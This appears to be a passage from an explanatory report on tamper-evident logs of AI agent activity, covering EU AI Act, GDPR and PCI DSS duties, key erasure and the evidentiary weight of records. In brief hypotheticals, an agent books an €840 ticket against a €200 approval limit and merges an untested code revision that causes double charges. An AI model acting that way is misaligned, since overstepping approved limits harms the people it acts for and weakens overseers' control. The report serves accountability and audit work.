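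Derived keys are harder to destroy than independent random keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting one event's key is useless while the operator still has the epoch key, which can regenerate it. The operator therefore has to destroy the epoch key too, after re-encrypting any other events in the batch that it wants to keep. The master secret poses the same problem, because it can regenerate every epoch key. Independent random keys take more storage, but they let an operator erase one customer's data without affecting anyone else's.

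After an erasure, the auditor can still confirm that the entry existed and where it came in the chain, but can check its content only if someone else kept a copy of the message and its salt.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | How long to keep records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logging of events | Not specified |
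| EU AI Act, Article 19 | The same providers | Keeping the logs they control | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Monitoring the system; keeping the logs they control | At least six months |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 17 | Organisations that handle personal data | Collecting no more than necessary; erasing data on request, with exceptions | No longer than necessary |
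| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment card data | Logging, and protecting logs from changes | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |

Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let its users monitor its operation. The wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, is broad and lets the provider decide most of what the logs contain.

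None of the AI Act's three logging duties applies yet. For stand-alone systems, they would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, are 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 19, into the EU's machinery regulation, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

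The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. The card industry enforces its security standard, PCI DSS, through contracts rather than law. Under the standard, a merchant may not store a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form. A recorder that copied a raw payment request into a tool-call entry could therefore break the standard.

None of these rules requires a signature, a Merkle tree or an outside log. Bindschaedler and colleagues make this point about Article 12. PCI DSS comes closest, because it requires companies to detect changes to their log files, which software usually does by comparing hashes.

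Technical standards could change what companies do even if the law stays the same. A company that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Birkholz and colleagues mention an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which is still a draft.

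A coding agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so the operator in the payments case has little or no duty under the Act to keep the conversation record. The GDPR, however, requires the operator to limit the personal data in it. A maintainer who wants the record to be available later should have the contract require the operator to keep it.

### The draft's eleven requirements

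Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven laws, standards and guidelines and derived eleven requirements that they say appear in all or most of them. The AI Act supports some of these requirements much better than others.

| Requirement | AI Act provision that the draft cites | Systems that the provision covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic logging | Article 12 | All high-risk systems |
| 2. Timestamps | Article 12(2), though the rule is in 12(3) | Remote biometric identification only |
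| 3. Who acted | Article 12(3) | Remote biometric identification only |
| 4. Type of action or event | Article 12 | All high-risk systems |
| 5. Inputs and outputs | Article 12(3) | Remote biometric identification only |
| 6. Retention | Article 19 | All high-risk systems |
| 7. Protection against tampering | None | Not applicable |
| 8. Support for incident response | None | Not applicable |
| 9. Detecting anomalies and risks | Article 12(2) | All high-risk systems |
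| 10. Human oversight | Article 26(5) | All high-risk systems |
| 11. Traceability | Article 12 | All high-risk systems |

Requirements 2, 3 and 5 are based on a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. The Act does not explicitly require other high-risk systems to log every prompt and reply. For requirement 7, the main reason to sign a record, the draft cites PCI DSS, two American frameworks for service providers and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but the passage it quotes from that last law is about lists of software components, not logs of what a system did.

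The format does not fully meet the requirements either. The draft says that records must support all eleven, but it leaves timestamps optional. For requirement 3, it relies on a field that lists the author of code as "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The biometric rule requires the names or other identification of the people who checked the result, so "human" would not be enough.

The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which is twice the AI Act's minimum and matches PCI DSS. But this is too short for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, which according to the draft requires 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage.

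### When one party wants a record kept and another wants it erased

Suppose the test output from the payments session includes a real customer's name. The customer asks the operator to erase it, but the maintainer wants the record kept for the dispute. The law could support either request. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

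The operator could therefore keep whatever the dispute requires, which probably doesn't include the customer's name. The revision numbers and test counts don't identify any customer, so it makes sense to put facts like these in the permanent part of the record and the free text in a part encrypted with keys the operator can destroy.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend automatically redacting common patterns of personal data and letting operators choose which types of entry to record. Redaction has to happen before signing, which could let the operator's software remove inconvenient text, so the record should mark every redaction. Their draft also recommends both write-once storage for log archives and timely deletion. An operator can do both only by encrypting the entries and storing the keys where it can erase them.

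Routine deletion may harm the maintainer more than any erasure request. If the customers sue eight months after the double charges, an operator that keeps logs for six months will already have legitimately deleted the evidence. The contract should require the operator to stop deleting related records as soon as either side reports a dispute. Logging erasures, as aiAuthZ does, also helps, because the auditor would see the date if the operator erased a test result the day after the maintainer complained.

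Hashes anchored on a public blockchain are the hardest part to erase, since nobody can remove them. Whether the hash of an erased message still counts as personal data may depend on what else links it to a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention policy. Brömme lists deletion rules among the open questions for blockchain-anchored records and advises keeping prompts, personal data and trade secrets in the company's own storage.

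### How much weight the records carry as evidence

Courts already deal with ordinary electronic logs, and some laws give extra weight to cryptographic evidence. EU law presumes that a qualified timestamp, issued by a supervised provider, gives the correct date and time and that the data has not changed. In US federal courts, a qualified person can authenticate a copy of a file by certifying that its hash matches the original's. Neither rule covers whether the log's contents were true.

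EU payment law gives less weight to a company's own records. Under PSD2, the payment services directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider's record that somebody used the customer's card or account is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. A bank might face this problem if the traveller denied authorising €840 for the business-class ticket. A signed approval with a €200 limit would be much better evidence of what the traveller agreed to.

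There seems to be no reported case yet of a court or regulator relying on a signed agent conversation record, or on a transparency log's receipt for one. Birkholz and colleagues expect some signers to claim that somebody stole their key, or to dispute the time of signing. A receipt from an independent log largely rebuts a dispute about the time. It rebuts a claim of theft only if the signer reported the theft after the log issued the receipt, and even then the thief may have used the key before anybody noticed.

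aiAuthZ issues receipts as QR codes, which suits disputes in which people submit screenshots. In Kodathala's tests, an average of 94% of the codes still verified after treatments such as compression, cropping and screenshots, whereas an ordinary digital signature on the image file failed after any change. But the gateway and the user share the secret key behind each receipt, so the gateway could have created the receipt itself. Kodathala acknowledges that a shared key gives outsiders less assurance than a public-key signature.

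Regulators may find anchored records most useful for establishing when a company learned of a problem. Brömme notes that providers of high-risk AI systems will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, important companies must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An anchored record of the first alert would make it hard for a company to claim that the alert arrived later. The record would not show that the company had met its other duties because, as Brömme points out, a company can accurately document a badly designed control. If the operator in the payments case had never required its agent to test the revision it merged, a perfect record would be evidence against the operator.
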